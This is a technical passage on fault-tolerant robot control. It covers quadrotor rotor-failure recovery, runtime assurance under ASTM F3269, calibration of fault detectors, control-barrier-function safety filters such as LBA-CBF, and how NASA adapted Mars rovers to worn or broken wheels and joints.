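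Other policies handle a rotor that loses only part of its thrust. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report 95 percent success in simulation, compared with 86 percent for existing adaptation methods. In real flights, a drone using the policy from *MAVEN* (2026) completed its course after one rotor lost 70 percent of its thrust, although training had covered losses only up to 50 percent.

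Losing 70 percent of a rotor's maximum thrust is a much milder problem than losing all of it. On Mueller and D'Andrea's drone, a rotor limited to 30 percent of its maximum thrust could still produce 1.14 N, almost the 1.23 N it needs in a normal hover. A drone with no thrust from one rotor has to fly in a completely different way, so success with partial losses is weak evidence that a drone can cope when a propeller comes off.

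### States from which the drone can recover

A drone's state, which includes its height, speed, tilt and rotation, is recoverable if the damaged drone can carry out some sequence of commands that would bring it under control without leaving the safe set. A real controller can recover from only some recoverable states, because it won't always find the right commands. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) presents a controller designed for large initial disturbances, to widen that range. No controller can recover a drone once every possible sequence of commands ends in a crash.

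A drone can become unrecoverable before anything has visibly gone wrong. If Mueller and D'Andrea's drone lost a rotor in hover and the other three kept producing the same thrust, it would tip 19 degrees in 0.1 seconds and 75 degrees in 0.2 seconds. The old controller would slow the tipping by reducing thrust on the opposite side, but it would also keep sending commands to the missing rotor.

A drone therefore loses more height the longer it takes to detect the failure. Suppose it accelerates downward at 5 m/s² until the new controller has leveled it, then slows its fall at 5 m/s². If the first stage lasts t seconds, the drone loses 2.5t² meters while speeding up and the same while slowing down, for a total of 5t² meters. If detection takes 0.03 seconds and leveling takes 0.30 seconds, the drone loses 5 × 0.33² = 0.54 m, close to the 0.55 m that Zhou and colleagues measured.

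| Detection delay | Height lost | Result from 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 s | 0.54 m | Recovers with 0.46 m to spare |
| 0.10 s | 0.80 m | Recovers with 0.20 m to spare |
| 0.20 s | 1.25 m | Hits the ground at about 1.6 m/s |

A drone starting from 1.0 m can tolerate a delay of at most about 0.15 seconds. Starting from 2.0 m raises the limit only to about 0.33 seconds, because the drone falls faster the longer it waits. In reality, a longer delay would be even more harmful, since the drone would also have more tilt to correct.

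The drone's speed when the rotor fails also matters. If it is already descending at 1 m/s, it loses 1.3 m of height even with a delay of only 0.03 seconds. The same failure at the same height, with the same detector and controller, then ends in a crash. A drone could recover from a rotor failure during more of its flight if it descended slowly near the ground, and it can follow this rule without knowing which rotor will fail.

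### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Simplex, a design from the late 1990s, combines a main controller with a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, because safety depends on the monitor, the backup and the switch between the two controllers.

The standards organization ASTM (2021) applies this idea to drones in its standard F3269, under the name runtime assurance. ASTM calls the main controller the complex function and the backup the recovery function. The monitor can track the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. Tracking only the effect can be too slow. On NASA's F-15, a monitor tripped at 6 g, but the load still passed 10 g.

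Under the 2021 edition, a safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop each part of the system, and a human can take the place of either controller, according to the engineering database GlobalSpec. The 2017 edition, also on GlobalSpec, advises keeping the backup's commands as simple as practical. It suggests treating repeated takeovers by the backup in one mission as a possible sign of a faulty main controller. The current edition includes appendices on neural-network adaptive flight control and on timing, according to ASTM.

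For a damaged drone, the arrangement works only under three conditions:

1. The monitor detects the problem in time.
2. The backup controller works on the damaged body.
3. The switch happens while the drone is in a state from which that backup can recover.

A standard hover controller does not meet the second condition for a backup after a rotor failure, because it tries to hold a heading, which is impossible on three rotors. This is true even though the controller is simple and may have flown successfully thousands of times.

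In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) prove that their controller can keep a drone exactly on its path after it loses a rotor. The proof assumes a reliable detector and an instant switch to three-rotor control, and they tested the controller only in simulation. With a real delay, the drone would first drift off the path. The proof then guarantees a return only if the drone is still near the path, and it doesn't account for a wall or the ground being in the way.

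One backup may not cover every kind of damage. NASA slides on a design based on the 2017 edition recommend several simple monitors instead of one complex one, along with a switch with more than two positions. For example, a drone could carry both a spinning controller and a parachute. The parachute would work no matter how many rotors had failed, but if it took a second to open, the drone would fall almost 5 m first. At a height of 3 m, only the spinning controller would help, while at 50 m the parachute might be safer. The 2017 edition advises considering the aircraft's state and the recovery times when choosing among backups.

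### False alarms and missed faults

Any monitor based on residuals can raise an alarm on a healthy drone or miss a real fault. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes missed faults more likely and usually delays detection.

Requiring several high readings in a row also reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose a monitor checks the residual 200 times a second, and noise pushes a healthy drone over the threshold in 1 percent of checks. If one high reading triggered the alarm, there would be two false alarms a second. If the monitor required five in a row and the readings were independent, there would be about one false alarm in 1.6 years of flight. The drone in the earlier example would lose about 7 cm of height during the extra 0.02 seconds. But readings are rarely independent, and a gust that lasts 0.1 seconds could produce 20 high readings in a row and trigger the alarm.

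The 2017 edition of F3269 warns that false alarms reduce users' confidence and disrupt operations. On a quadrotor they are also dangerous. When Zhou and colleagues' software classifies a rotor as failed, it sets that rotor's thrust to zero, so a false alarm shuts down a working rotor and makes an undamaged drone spin. If a rotor has failed but the software flags the one next to it, the drone loses two adjacent rotors, which Mueller and D'Andrea's method doesn't cover.

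Missed faults are harder to measure because researchers have to create the faults. Zhou and colleagues' detector missed no faults in 80 simulated flights, but its true miss rate for those kinds of failure could still be as high as 3.7 percent. They acknowledge that it may miss very slight or brief faults.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from recorded data without assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose engineers fly a healthy drone 99 times, record the largest residual in each flight, and set the threshold at the highest of these 99 values. If the next healthy flight is flown under the same conditions, its largest residual is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 flights. The chance that it exceeds the threshold and triggers a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

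For other rates, the engineers sort the n recorded values from smallest to largest and use the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the acceptable share of flights with a false alarm. With 199 flights and a rate of 5 percent, this is the 190th value. The guarantee holds on average over repeated calibrations, so the threshold from any one set of flights can give a somewhat higher or lower false alarm rate.

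This procedure uses only healthy flights, so it gives no bound on missed faults. A crack that leaves the residual within its normal range will never trigger the alarm, however many flights the engineers record. They could calibrate a second threshold on flights with deliberate faults, but the bound on missed faults would then apply only to a similar mix of faults.

Even a 1 percent false alarm rate may be too high. Suppose a rotor fails in one flight out of 10,000, and one in ten switches to the spinning controller ends in a crash. In 10,000 flights, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms, which would cause about 10 crashes, and it would save at most one drone. To prevent more crashes than it causes, it would need a false alarm rate below about 0.09 percent, which requires more than 1,100 healthy calibration flights.

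The guarantee also depends on new flights resembling the recorded ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. A rotor failure breaks this assumption, which is harmless at first because the alarm should go off. But if the damaged drone keeps flying, it still needs a monitor for its next fault. Its spin and vibration change the residuals, so the old threshold may trigger the alarm constantly. If the software recalibrates on the damaged drone, it may treat early signs of a second failure as normal. Wear and repairs can also invalidate the old threshold, even when the drone still flies well.

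Adaptation can also hide a fault. *MAVEN*'s policy kept the drone on course with only a slight loss of agility after one rotor lost most of its thrust, so a monitor that checked only the flight path might detect little. Comparing each motor's speed with the thrust it produces would be a better check, because a damaged propeller produces less thrust at the same speed even when the policy compensates for the damage.

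### When a robot can stop safely

When a robot's self-model is in doubt, the simplest backup is to stop. Stopping is safe only if the robot can reach a stationary state from its current one and stay there without further control. A factory arm with working brakes usually meets both requirements. But if a brake is worn, cutting the power could let the arm drop its load on someone. If the arm has pinned a person against a wall, a stopped arm keeps pressing on them.

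A flying drone can't stop safely by switching off its motors, because it would fall almost 5 m in the first second. In *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025), researchers cut the motors of an intact drone for one to three seconds in midair, and a learned policy recovered control in all 13 trials. A drone with a missing rotor would have less thrust to stop its fall. If Zhou and colleagues' 1.15 kg drone fell from 10 m, it would hit the ground at about 14 m/s with 113 joules of energy, enough to injure someone badly.

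The closest thing to a safe stop is a controlled landing, which took Mueller and D'Andrea's damaged drone 1.7 seconds from a height of about 2 m. A landing also needs clear ground. If a damaged drone had a 2 percent chance of crashing in every 10 seconds of flight, a one-minute flight to an empty field would carry an 11 percent risk of a crash. That flight might still be safer than landing immediately on a busy road, but not if the route passes over a crowd.

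Whether a robot can stop safely depends on where it is. A drone 10 cm above empty ground can switch off. A wheeled robot can stop almost anywhere on level ground, but on a railroad crossing it has to keep moving, even with a damaged wheel.

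## A safety filter that re-estimates the dynamics

Unlike a backup controller, a safety filter leaves the main controller running and changes only the commands that its model predicts will be unsafe. Many filters base this decision on a control barrier function, and their guarantees hold only while the model fits the robot. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a filter that re-estimates its model many times a second.

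### The safe set and the next step

A control barrier function, h, assigns every state of the robot a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. For a robot facing a wall, h could be the distance to the wall in meters. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an introduction to the method, defines a system as safe if it always stays in the safe set after starting there.

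A filter that acted only when h reached zero would often be too late, so it limits how quickly h can fall. If the robot updates its command in fixed time steps, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

Here γ is the largest share of the remaining margin that the robot may use in one step. As *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, a smaller γ keeps the robot farther from the boundary. If the robot starts in the safe set and every command meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

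The filter checks each command from the main controller and passes it through unchanged if it meets the condition. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest permitted command, usually by minimizing the squared difference from the original.

Some filters work in continuous time and limit the rate at which h falls:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α plays a similar role to γ. This version is usually an easy optimization problem, while the version with time steps can be much harder, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes.

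The robot can measure its current state, but it has to predict the next one with its dynamic self-model. If damage changes how the robot responds to commands, the filter checks the condition for a state that the robot won't reach, so the robot can pass the check at every step and still collide.

### A robot 1 m from a wall

Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall, each step lasts 0.5 seconds, and γ is 0.8, so the robot may use up at most 80 percent of the remaining distance in one step. The model has one unknown number, the effectiveness of the motors, which is the robot's actual speed divided by the commanded speed:

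next distance = distance − 0.5 × effectiveness × commanded speed

If the filter assumes an effectiveness of 1, it lets the robot move 0.8 m in 0.5 s, so it limits the commanded speed to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 m/s. If the true effectiveness is 1.5, the robot moves 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 1.2 m at that command and hits the wall.

The filter could instead keep two models, with effectiveness 1 and 1.5, and require the command to satisfy the condition for both. The second model gives the lower of the two limits, 1.6/1.5 = 1.07 m/s. The table shows how far the robot would try to move in one step.

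| Models in the filter | Speed limit | True value 1 | True value 1.5 | True value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.20 m (collision) | 1.60 m (collision) |
| 1 and 1.5 | 1.07 m/s | 0.53 m | 0.80 m | 1.07 m (collision) |

Keeping both models prevents the collision at 1.5 but not at 2, a value that neither model represents.

The robot hits the wall when the true effectiveness is more than 1/γ times the highest value in the filter. With γ at 0.8, this factor is 1.25. Lowering γ to 0.4 raises it to 2.5, and a robot with a true value of 2 would then move only 0.53 m. Approaching the wall more slowly therefore gives some protection against unmodeled changes.

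The danger in this example comes from motors that are stronger than expected, perhaps because a technician has replaced a worn one. When a robot is braking, the danger is weak brakes, so no single value is cautious in every situation.

### Robust filters

A robust filter requires the condition to hold for every model in a fixed range. Its guarantee applies as long as the true value stays within that range, but the filter can make the robot slow. If engineers allow for any effectiveness between 0.5 and 3, the speed limit 1 m from the wall falls to 0.53 m/s. A robot with a true effectiveness of 1 then needs eight steps to get within 10 cm of the wall, compared with two under the original limit. Because the range is fixed, collecting more data does not raise the speed limit.

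Another kind of robust filter adds a margin to the condition. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use conditions such as

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h + p·y + q·y²

where y measures how strongly the command affects h, and p and q set the size of the margin. Let d be the largest difference between the command and what the motors carry out. If d is no more than p, the robot stays in the safe set. If d is larger, the robot may leave the set, but h can't fall below

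−(d − p)² / (4qα)

For a robot approaching a wall, y is 1. With α = 1, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the robot can exceed its commanded speed by up to 0.2 m/s and stay in the safe set. If it exceeds the command by 0.4 m/s, h could fall to −0.04/0.4 = −0.1, which is 10 cm past the boundary. Engineers who expect such an error could place the boundary more than 10 cm in front of the real wall.

Engineers can build this filter without an estimate of d, but they need one to calculate what the filter guarantees. The method also covers errors in the robot's measurement of its own state. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that a suitable margin exists for any ordinary barrier function if commands have no upper limit. Real motors have limits, and damage can lower them.

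### Filters that learn

An adaptive filter corrects its model while the robot moves. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) presents an early version. This filter estimates forces such as friction but assumes that the effect of each command is known, so it wouldn't cover the motors in the wall example.

Suppose instead that a steady wind pushes the robot toward the wall at an unknown speed, which the filter estimates. The proof follows the quantity

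h − e²/(2G)

where e is the error in the estimate and G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the estimate changes. If this quantity starts at zero or above and never falls, h can't become negative, even if the estimate never becomes accurate. The gain must therefore be at least c²/(2h₀), where c is the largest possible initial error and h₀ is the initial value of h. With an error of up to 0.5 m/s and a starting distance of 1 m, the minimum gain is 0.125. If the robot starts only 10 cm from the wall, it is 1.25, ten times as high.

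The proof also needs a stricter condition than an ordinary filter does. According to the current estimate, h must never fall, which would stop the robot from ever approaching the wall. Taylor and Ames avoid this with a barrier function that stays constant until the robot is close to the boundary. In a simulation of one car following another, their filter kept a 1.8-second gap even though its initial friction estimates were ten times too high. They also give an example in which the ordinary condition fails during learning. The estimate and the state make each other oscillate, and the state repeatedly leaves the safe set.

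Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, show that a filter that begins to act only near the boundary can make the command switch rapidly between two values. They combine the robust and adaptive approaches. Their filter lets h fall as an ordinary filter does, but keeps the robot inside a smaller set:

h ≥ c²/(2G)

Here c is the largest error the estimate could have. If c is 0.5 and the gain G is 1.25, the robot stays at least 10 cm from the wall. The filter also discards values that its measurements have ruled out. If this halves c, the required distance shrinks to 2.5 cm. A higher gain would shrink it too, but Lopez and colleagues warn that fast adaptation has well-known side effects. On the X-15, for example, a high gain led to a limit cycle.

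The proof assumes that the unknown value lies in a known range and stays constant, but damage can change the value. AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that the range shrinks as data accumulates and doesn't widen again when the dynamics change. If an hour of normal driving rules out weak motors, the range will still exclude them after a motor weakens.

Other filters also allow for uncertainty in the effect of the command itself:

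- Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, start with a wide range of models and narrow it with data.
- Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, keep a safety buffer that shrinks as the controller learns, without special test movements. One of their two designs allows for motors of unknown effectiveness, though it still assumes that this effectiveness is constant.
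- Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, predict where a previously certified backup controller would take the robot and add a margin for errors in the estimates. After damage, that certificate would have to cover the new body.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of safety filter. Robust filters give up performance to cover the worst case, while filters that learn separately from enforcing safety may allow safety violations before the estimate settles.

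### How LBA-CBF chooses its models

LBA-CBF, short for look-back adaptive control barrier functions, is meant for sudden changes. Engineers first prepare a bank of candidate models, usually a grid of values for quantities such as wind and payload. At every step, the filter does the following:

1. Each model predicts the current state from the previous state and command.
2. The filter squares each prediction error and adds up the errors over the last W steps. It weights them so that, for example, positions and speeds count comparably.
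3. It keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance, η, of the lowest total.
4. It finds the command closest to the original one that meets the barrier condition for every model it has kept.

If η is zero, the filter normally keeps only the best-fitting model. If η is large enough, it keeps the whole bank and becomes a robust filter. Errors from before a change stop counting after W steps, so the filter can again keep models that fitted badly earlier.

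In the wall example, the bank would contain models with effectiveness 1 and 1.5. Suppose W is 3 and the robot is commanded to drive at 0.4 m/s when its effectiveness jumps from 1 to 1.5. It used to move 0.2 m per step and now moves 0.3 m, so the wrong model adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its total at each step.

| Steps since the change | Total, model 1 | Total, model 1.5 | Kept if η = 0 | Kept if η = 0.015 |
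|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.5 | Both |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

One step after the change, the filter with η = 0 would still allow 1.6 m/s at a distance of 1 m, and the robot would hit the wall. The filter with the tolerance would have lowered the limit to 1.07 m/s. But neither filter would help with the first command after the change, because the robot has no data yet. A larger tolerance, of at least 0.03, would keep both models throughout.

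The tolerance also helps when the robot's motion is uninformative. At a commanded 0.05 m/s, the two predictions differ by only 1.25 cm per step, so the totals stay close and the filter with η = 0.015 keeps both models. With η = 0, measurement noise could determine which model sets the speed limit.

### The conditions of the safety theorem

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set if five conditions hold, the first at the start and the other four at every step.

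1. **Safe start.** The robot's initial state meets all the barrier conditions. SafeOpt also needs a safe start.
2. **A cautious model in the bank.** The bank contains at least one model whose predicted barrier value is no higher than the true one for every permitted command. The same model has to meet this requirement for all the commands.
3. **The filter keeps that model.** The tolerance is large enough to retain it.
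4. **A feasible command.** At least one permitted command meets the barrier condition for every model the filter has kept.
5. **Compatibility at the moment of change.** The change in dynamics doesn't by itself violate a condition that the robot has already met.

The bank doesn't have to contain the true model. If the true effectiveness is 1.25 and the robot can only drive forward, the model with 1.5 is cautious enough. If the robot can also reverse, that model no longer qualifies, because it predicts the robot will back away from the wall faster than it can. The proof uses the second condition only for the command the filter finally chooses, so a weaker condition would be enough.

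If the true effectiveness is 2, no model in the example's bank is cautious. At a commanded 0.4 m/s, the robot moves 0.4 m per step, while the closest model predicts 0.3 m. The filter would still choose that model because it only compares the models with each other. An extra alarm could detect when even the lowest total is unusually high and switch to a backup controller.

The third condition is hard to check because the robot can't identify the cautious model, so AL-Sunni and colleagues choose η by experiment. Only a setting that keeps the whole bank is certain to meet the condition, but it makes the filter as cautious as the robust one.

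Keeping more models also makes the fourth condition harder to meet. If a drone is in a narrow corridor and the filter keeps one model with strong wind from the left and another with strong wind from the right, there may be no command that is safe under both. In such cases, the software in the simulations applied the main controller's command unfiltered.

The fifth condition matters when a command takes more than one step to affect h. Suppose a new command takes one step to reach the wheels, and the robot is 1 m from the wall at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s. With effectiveness 1, it will move 0.75 m in the next step, which is within the limit. If a dragging part breaks off and the effectiveness jumps to 1.5, the next step would carry it 1.125 m, so it will hit the wall before any new command takes effect. A filter could prevent this only by limiting the robot's speed beforehand.

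### Simulated flights through five gates

AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a drone that had to descend through five gates, each 0.84 m wide. The main controller flew straight toward the goal, so the filter had to handle all obstacle avoidance. The sideways wind reversed three times without warning, and the drone carried an unknown payload equal to 30 percent of its mass. The bank held 11,341 models, and the filter used data from the last five steps, or 0.1 seconds.

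Each filter was tested in flights from the same 26 starting points. The last column shows the sum of the squared changes the filter made to the commands, averaged over 13 starts from which every filter with a figure in that column succeeded.

| Filter | No collision | Reached the goal safely | Total change to commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true model | 100% | 100% | 47.2 |
| LBA-CBF, η = 0 | 100% | 100% | 42.6 |
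| Robust adaptive | 88% | 88% | 395.2 |
| L1 adaptive (estimates an outside force) | 69% | 62% | 61.1 |
| Disturbance observer (estimates an outside force) | 62% | 62% | 73.4 |
| Robust | 100% | 0% | – |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | – |

The robust filter avoided every obstacle because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and never came back. LBA-CBF did as well as the filter that received the true model, but 26 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 percent. LBA-CBF's three-run lead over the robust adaptive filter could be due to chance, but the difference in how much the two filters changed the commands is more convincing.

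The comparison also favored LBA-CBF because its bank included the payload, which changes how strongly the drone responds to its rotors, while the three adaptive filters treated everything unknown as an outside force. These filters might do better with a model that included the payload. Every collision under these filters came after the software found no feasible command and passed on the unfiltered one, so a better fallback might also have prevented some collisions.

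The tolerance did make the flights more cautious. On the original course and randomly altered versions of it, the median closest distance to an obstacle was 16.7 cm with η = 0, 21.0 cm with η = 0.01 and 26.7 cm with η = 0.05.

### Tests on a drone and a race car

The researchers then used a Crazyflie 2.1, a small drone, and measured its position with external cameras. The bank had 250,000 combinations of sideways force. In all the tests, they compared LBA-CBF with the same controller using a fixed model.

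| Test | Fixed model | LBA-CBF |
|---|---|---|
| Hover beside an obstacle in a fan's wind | Crashed after about 8 seconds | Stayed clear for more than twice as long |
| Fly past an obstacle in the wind | Left the safe set in 6 of 8 flights | Stayed in the safe set in all 8 |
| Hover with a swinging load | Left the safe set | Stayed in the safe set |
| Race car with slippery plastic tires | Crashed | Completed 6 laps |
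| Race car with rubber tires | Crashed | Completed 5 laps |

During the swinging-load test with LBA-CBF, the researchers also cut the rope in flight to create a sudden change. For the car, the bank contained 10,000 combinations of tire stiffness and friction, and a planner used the selected model instead of a separate filter. The fixed model came from measurements on rubber tires, but the car using it crashed on rubber tires too. It was therefore a weak baseline, and the result is little evidence of how LBA-CBF compares with a well-tuned controller.

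All the hardware tests used η = 0, so the filter relied on the best-fitting model alone. The results show that the filter can find a useful model quickly, but they don't test the protection that comes from keeping several models. With η = 0, the theorem applies only if the best-fitting model is also cautious enough. Eight successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 percent.

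### From wind and payload to broken parts

The LBA-CBF experiments cover wind, payload and friction, but not structural damage. A bank could in principle include weak motors or locked joints, but it would soon become very large. The earlier grid for a walking robot had 84 single joint faults. Combining each with the 11,340 grid points in the simulated drone's bank would give about 950,000 models. At the speed AL-Sunni and colleagues measured on a laptop processor for their largest timed bank, one update would take about 84 milliseconds, more than four times the drone's 20-millisecond control step. A graphics processor could be faster, but a walking robot's models would take longer to calculate.

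Damage can also change what h should be. LBA-CBF re-estimates how the robot moves from one state to the next but keeps the same barrier function. For the bent arm described earlier, h would be the distance from the modeled tip to the obstacle, so it could stay positive while the real tip hit the obstacle.

Re-estimating the dynamics wouldn't reveal this error, because a model of the intact arm still predicts the encoder readings correctly and gets the best score. The filter would need a new geometric model to recalculate h.

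### When the filter causes the failure

A filter can keep h positive and still make the robot unstable. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three variables. The filter must keep a position, x₁, at zero or above. Its speed is x₂, and a third variable, which the filter doesn't monitor, changes at the rate

3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃

Without the filter, the main controller stabilizes the system whether a is −1 or 1. With the filter, the system remains stable if a is −1, but if a is 1, x₃ grows without limit while the position stays in the safe set. When x₃ is positive, it tends to grow by itself, and the controller can reverse this only by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative enough, which the filter prevents.

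The two cases use the same filter, so a filter that passed every test on the intact robot could become harmful if damage changed a from −1 to 1, and an alarm based only on h would not go off.

Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated cart that balances a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. They added a rule to stabilize the cart, but it worked only when the filter allowed h to change quickly. For a robot near a ledge, such drift could be more dangerous than a fallen pole.

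A filter can also remove the main controller's tolerance for model errors. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the controller has a gain margin of 8.14 decibels, so its gain could change by a factor of about 2.5 before the system became unstable. The phase margin, which measures tolerance for delay, is 47.2 degrees. Both margins fall to zero when the filter is active.

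This happens because the filter holds the second variable at its limit and no longer responds to the first one. All the simulated paths still reached their target, so a margin of zero at the boundary doesn't mean the system will become unstable. But it leaves no tolerance for model error where the robot is closest to danger.

Autenrieb and colleagues propose filtering the target the controller receives instead of the command it sends to the motors. The original controller then continues to work as designed. The filter can still affect stability, but they derive a limit on how strongly it may react. Their filter uses a model to predict the combined motion of the vehicle and its controller, and damage to the vehicle would make this model wrong too. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) also filters the target and adds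 a margin for the difference between the real system and its reference model during adaptation.

A safety filter can also leave a robot stuck. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter can create new resting points on the boundary of the safe set, even if the main controller would always reach its goal without the filter. For example, a robot may stop in front of an obstacle because the controller keeps pushing it forward and the filter keeps canceling the push. Some of these points are stable, so a small nudge won't free the robot. They also show that choosing a different h for the same safe set, or a different α, doesn't remove these points. A planner would have to notice the lack of progress and choose another route, and on a damaged drone it would have to do so before the battery ran out.

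## Mars rovers with worn and broken parts

When a part of a NASA Mars rover wears out or breaks, engineers on Earth do most of the adapting. The rover usually stays parked while a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California works out what has changed and tries new ways of driving on a test rover. The team sends the new commands to Mars only after these tests.

### Spirit's dragging wheel

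Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, landed in 2004, each with six powered wheels. Spirit's right front wheel began to show signs of wear after six times its design life. JPL tested driving backward on the other five wheels with a model of the rover and developed commands to help Spirit steer. It then had Spirit drive this way to save the worn wheel for difficult terrain.

A rover with a dragging wheel veers to one side. JPL's *Spirit front wheel digs a trench* describes how engineers measured this effect at different distances, slopes, headings and levels of friction. The correction that drivers had to make depended on all four. Two navigation experts then turned the results into logic for the rover's computer, which in effect gave Spirit a new dynamic self-model.

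The motor in one of Spirit's wheels failed on March 13, 2006. According to Mars Daily, it drew more current than normal, then none at all, and engineers concluded from tests at JPL's duplicate rover facility that it was no longer usable. Spirit drove on for three years, dragging the wheel. JPL's *No Wheel Stall in Diagnostic Drive* (2009) recounts that in April 2009 the rover broke through a crust and sank into soft sand. *Spirit Rover Stuck in Martian Dirt* notes that the situation was harder because only five wheels were powered. The tests on Earth could show how a five-wheeled rover behaves on a known surface, but not what lay under the surface on Mars.

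In December 2009 the engineers retested Spirit's failed right-front wheel. Until then they had generally regarded the failure as permanent, although they had no clear theory of its cause, according to JPL's *Unexpected Wheel Test Results* (2009). JPL's *Right-Front Wheel Rotations* (2009) reports that a few days later the wheel turned apparently normally in the first three of four short drives, but stopped early in the last. The engineers' model of Spirit's body had been incomplete, perhaps for years. Occasional retests might have revealed this sooner, though nobody can tell whether the wheel would have turned earlier.

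### Opportunity's shoulder joint

In November 2005 a shoulder motor in Opportunity's arm stalled, probably because of a broken coil. The rover normally drove with the arm folded under its body. If the motor had failed permanently while the arm was folded, the rover could have lost the use of the arm's tools.

Before launch, the engineers had tested driving with the arm partly extended. *NASA's Mars Rover Opportunity Moves Stalled Robotic Arm* reports that they planned to review those tests, and probably run new ones, before deciding. Opportunity stood still for almost two months, then drove a few meters on January 19, 2006, with its elbow sticking out, according to *Mars Rover Opportunity Takes First Drive in Nearly Two Months* (2006). JPL's *Opportunity's Arm in 'Hover-Stow' Position* (2006) describes the new way of carrying the arm, which the team used only for short drives over smooth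 terrain.

The team later settled on folding the arm just before each drive and unfolding it promptly afterward. According to Mars Daily, this reduced the chance of the joint sticking permanently in a bad position. In April 2008 the motor stalled again, with the arm barely unfolded. The team could take its time because "the rover is stable and safe in its current situation," as JPL's John Callas said in the lab's *Shoulder Motor Balks on Opportunity Rover's Robotic Arm*.

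It took six weeks to get Opportunity's arm out in front of the rover, where it would have to stay for the rest of the mission, according to The Planetary Society's *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update*. JPL's *Rover Flight Director Report* describes extensive tests on Earth to make sure the extended arm wouldn't hit rocks or shake badly enough to be damaged.

### How Curiosity's traction control works

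Curiosity landed in August 2012, and its wheels began to wear unexpectedly fast in October 2013. The wheels are 50 cm across, with an aluminum skin only 0.75 mm thick between raised treads called grousers. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) attributes the damage to pointed rocks embedded in the ground and to software that drove every wheel at the same speed.

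That software assumed flat ground. A wheel climbing a rock has to travel farther than the others in the same time, so the other five push it against the rock, and a sharp tip can puncture the skin. Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues (2020), in *Terrain-adaptive wheel speed control on the Curiosity Mars rover*, describe a replacement called traction control. Eight times a second, it does the following:

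1. It measures how fast the body is rotating, and the angles and rotation rates of the suspension arms.
2. From these measurements and the rover's known geometry, it calculates which way the center of each wheel is moving. For this step it assumes that the body moves forward at its flat-ground speed.
3. It uses that direction to estimate the slope under each wheel.
4. It calculates how fast each wheel should turn to roll without slipping, then scales the speeds so that the fastest wheel runs at its maximum.

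If the left front wheel climbs a 30-degree face while the others stay on level ground, it has to travel 1/cos 30° = 1.15 times as far as they do, ignoring the rotation of the suspension. It can't exceed its maximum speed, so the software slows the other five wheels to about 87 percent of their maximum speed.

The slope estimate does not use the commanded or measured wheel speeds. Toupet and colleagues gave up some accuracy to keep the software's output from affecting its next input, because that feedback could have made the software unstable. The network on NASA's F-15 had this kind of feedback, and its weights grew until the controller oscillated.

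Traction control responds to the terrain but not to damage. It never updates the geometry that engineers gave it, so it treats a cracked wheel like a new one.

### Tests on Earth and on Mars

JPL tested the software on two rovers. One has the same mass as Curiosity and runs the same flight software. The other, called Scarecrow, has a mass of 318 kg, so it weighs about as much on Earth as Curiosity does on Mars. The engineers drove over sand, ramps, rocks and slopes of up to 20 degrees, and tried driving with one wheel disabled.

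Force sensors showed that traction control reduced the load by 19 percent on the leading front wheels and 11 percent on the leading middle wheels. The reductions were smaller on rougher ground. The engineers ran only a few trials on each of many terrains, so these figures are rough averages.

The tests also exposed a new hazard. On one rocky course, the first version of the software made the left middle wheel lift off the ground in all three trials, and in at least one the wheel kept rising until the operator stopped the drive. A raised wheel puts more load on the others. The engineers added a routine that detects a rising wheel from its low motor current and the angle and speed of its suspension arm, then changes the speed of the other wheel on that arm. In three more trials, the wheel came back down.

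The team first checked that the rover on Mars had saved the right settings, then had it drive 5 m and then 20 m. JPL approved the software for regular use in April 2017, three and a half years after the rapid damage began.

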